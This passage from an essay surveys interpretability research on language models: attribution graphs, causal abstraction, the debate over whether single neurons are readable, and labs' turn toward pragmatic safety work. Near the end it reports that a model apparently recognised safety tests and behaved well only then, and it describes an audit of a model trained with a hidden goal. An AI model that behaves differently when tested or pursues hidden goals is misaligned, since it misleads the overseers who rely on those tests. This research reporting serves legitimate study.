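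Even a feature that everyone agreed on might have no effect on behaviour. Hu and colleagues list evidence that language models encode grammatical properties their task does not require, and that how accurately a decoder reads out a property is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depends on it. Similarly, in 2018 Grootswagers and colleagues could decode a picture's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

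### A two-step question about Dallas

To find out what a feature does, researchers have to follow its effects. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one way to do this. The researchers build a replacement model, a partial copy of the language model in which features that are easier to interpret replace the MLP neurons. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It learns to predict what the MLPs will add to the residual stream rather than to rebuild a layer's activity, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output.

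In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have stored a direct link between the two cities or worked out the state first, and the graph suggested that it did some of both. One path ran straight from Dallas to Austin. Another ran from Dallas to a group of features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer.

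If the two-step path matters, replacing Texas with another state inside the model should change the answer, even though the prompt still mentions Dallas. The researchers suppressed the Texas features during the Dallas run and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". A table of prompts and answers could not have shown that these features affect the answer. Labeling the features "Texas" could not have shown it either, because the label would fit equally well if they had no influence on the output.

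Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only part of the mechanism. The replacement model, in which features replace the MLPs, matched the original model's output only about half the time. The researchers therefore add error terms to each graph for what the features miss. They also take the model's attention as given, so a graph does not explain why the model carried information from one word to another.

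The two-step path does not seem to be an artefact of the transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits through a model's own neurons and needed no more neurons than autoencoder features to do so. On the same kind of question about cities and capitals, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

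### When a simple algorithm explains a network

Geiger and colleagues have a general account of what experiments like the Dallas one can establish. They call the basic experiment an interchange intervention. The researcher runs a network on one input but sets some of its units to the values they would have had on another. Suppose someone proposes a simple algorithm as an explanation of the network. Each variable in the algorithm has to correspond to a group of units, with a rule for translating the units' activity into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matched interventions on both always give matched results:

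τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. L_i is the network after an intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention ω(i). The function τ maps each state of the network to a state of the algorithm.

They illustrate this with a small network that takes four binary digits. The proposed algorithm checks whether the first two digits match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs "yes" if the two checks agree. In the network, a pair of units computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, with negative values set to zero. Their sum, a, is 0 if the first two digits match and 1 if they differ. Another pair of units gives b in the same way for the last two digits. The remaining units combine these into

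y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and y = 0 counts as "yes".

When the input is 0, 0, 1, 0, the first two digits match and the last two differ, so the algorithm outputs "no". In the network, a is 0 and b is 1, which makes y equal to 0.01, also a "no". An intervention then sets the first pair of units to the values they would have if the first two digits were 1 and 0. This makes a equal to 1 and y equal to 0, so the network's answer changes to "yes". In the algorithm, the matching intervention changes the first check to "differ". The two checks then agree, so the algorithm's answer also changes to "yes". The same correspondence holds for every other intervention of this kind, so the algorithm, with seven variables, explains a network with thirteen.

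A second algorithm gives the same answers as the first on all 16 inputs, so no set of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two. It also records whether the first two digits match, but it computes its answer from all four digits in a single step and never uses that record. The interchange distinguishes the algorithms because changing the record in the second one does not change its answer.

This makes Kaplan and Craver's requirement more precise, since the algorithm's variables have to correspond to parts of the system and its dependencies to causal relations among them. But the result depends on which translations a researcher allows. In the second algorithm, the record and the answer agree exactly when the last two digits match. Someone could therefore define "the last two match" as "the record and the answer agree", and the second algorithm would pass as an implementation of the first.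 On this definition, changing the first check while holding the second fixed means changing the answer by hand. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that loose translations could permit too many claims about what a system represents. Even researchers who can intervene on a network however they like have to justify how they divide it into variables.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

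Autoencoders seemed necessary because neurons seemed unreadable, but in autumn 2026 several researchers challenged that premise. The best-known challenge was *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the feature was being stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now thinks they were wrong, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

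InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely unreadable. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with architectural changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

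An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Tools and models have improved since then, but Cammarata says the result also depends on how functions are counted. One neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one function that expanded to related inputs, but a researcher who saw only the final set of responses might count two. Including weaker activations also brings in more loosely related topics, so the 90% figure is rough.

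Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran tests that depend less on such judgements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that any such simulation could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

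Random text rarely mentions ships, so even a crude description of a ship neuron would do well, which makes the 95% less impressive than it sounds. The simulation is a harder test because the description must capture the activity that the rest of the model relies on, though only where the neuron is strongly active.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output instead of its tuning. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the Bible. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. The program is called John the Ripper, and the Bible question asks who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatically generated label, based on what activates the neuron, omits the name. Neuroscientists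 who know a cell's tuning but not its targets could easily miss what the cell does in the same way.

Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons were generally related to the fact. The 1% can't be used to check Cammarata's 90%, because it leaves out neurons that contributed different concepts on different occasions but only one at a time.

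Critics accept much of this but dispute how far it goes. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even the model Tigges and colleagues used keeps 320 neurons per layer after pruning. In a model with 40 layers, that would be 12,800 for every token. A reader could understand each neuron and still not follow what they do together, which is the difficulty Lillicrap and Kording raised about compression.

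The connections between interpretable neurons may be harder to interpret than the neurons themselves. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress features in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, rather than in the neurons. Suppose the stream held only two numbers, with a ship neuron writing along (1, 0) and a violin neuron reading along (0.3, 0.95). Ship activity of 10 would add 3 to the violin neuron's input only because the directions overlap. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. They warn that the problem would remain even with perfect features, since two features never active together could still appear strongly connected. A connectome has a similar limitation,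 because it shows which cells touch but not which contacts matter for a given behaviour.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, calls attention to the prompts on which researchers test a neuron. One original reason for interpreting language models was to anticipate what they would do in situations nobody had tried. A description checked against ordinary text may not hold in those situations, just as a tuning curve measured with bars may not hold for a forest.

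The neuron results still have practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output, without further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as trained methods did.

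### From a selective unit to a mechanism

Researchers still have to get from a selective unit to a mechanism, whether they start from neurons or from autoencoder features. Hu and colleagues set out five steps for doing so. They also caution that results depend on how researchers measure them. For example, swapping activity between two prompts can give different results depending on how the prompts differ and how researchers score the outcome.

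Researchers who study trained networks first treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode what an animal was doing in a task after excluding every individually selective neuron, so single cells may be the wrong unit to study. The next step is to test whether the system uses the information, most directly by removing it and observing what changes downstream.

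An effect on behaviour still doesn't show what the unit does. Suddenly silencing a particular region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after permanent damage to that region. Silencing the region upsets the circuits that receive its signals, so the experiment exaggerates the region's role in the song. Ablation in a language model can instead understate a unit's role. When researchers remove an attention head, which carries information between tokens, later parts of the model partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state the operation they think a unit performs and to predict where, when and how much its removal will matter.

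The fourth step is to work out how the parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, both sides of a frontal area called the anterior lateral motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might hold the plan alone, both might hold copies, or each might depend on the other. Recordings from undisturbed mice were compatible with all three. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side and found that its activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore hold the plan and restore the other.

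The last step is to look for what stays the same across other conditions and networks, and then to reconsider the choice of unit. Some language model circuits keep the same algorithm as training continues or as models get larger, even though different components carry it out. An explanation based on the algorithm would still apply after these changes, while one based on particular neurons would not.

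By these standards, the neuron studies have made a good case that neurons are reasonable units to start from and shown that the models depend on the neurons' strongest activity. The Dallas experiment got further because the researchers predicted how one step would affect the next and tested the prediction, but only for one type of question in one model. Hu and colleagues add that even a complete mechanism found in a model trained on scientific data is only a hypothesis about the world the data came from. Likewise, a mechanism found in a network used as a model of the brain would be only a hypothesis about the brain.

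### Whether full understanding is a reachable goal

Turner and colleagues say the field's ambitious hope is to read a network the way people read a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent advances had opened up the possibility of understanding AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. Cammarata thinks the prospects are much better than they used to look, because researchers can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first.

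Two of the leading teams have moved away from complete reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announced that the company's interpretability team had turned to work with measurable benefits for safety. The team described near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach", citing superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and the way models compensate for damage. It added that models now work through long exchanges and use outside tools, which makes the algorithms researchers must explain much more complicated.

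The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and was disappointed. It had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Mechanists value explanations partly because they give control, but the team's favourite example of the new approach achieved control with very little understanding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it could often recognise a test. To suppress that recognition, researchers took the difference in activity between a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activity. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

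*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this way of judging methods selects the wrong research. If every method has to beat simpler alternatives that don't use the model's internals, the methods that survive will be those that improve the metric, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Neuroscience might have been affected similarly if researchers had spent a century mapping V1 for its usefulness in diagnosing eye disease.

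Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its focus too. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, and that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have behaved badly in ways that need investigating, and newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from what they write.

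Neither team has shown that full understanding is impossible, and the Google DeepMind team says that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment. Some of its pessimism in 2025 was based on autoencoders and superposition, and that part of its case would be weaker if single neurons prove as readable as the 2026 studies suggest. Those studies do not address its other reasons, such as the length of the exchanges and the way models compensate for damage.

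Google DeepMind's team also thinks researchers can measure understanding itself by making predictions that could fail. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it, so the answer was known in advance, as it was for Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model only through its ordinary interface, failed. But the successful teams could also search the model's training data, where they found some of their best clues, so they did not have to explain how the model worked.
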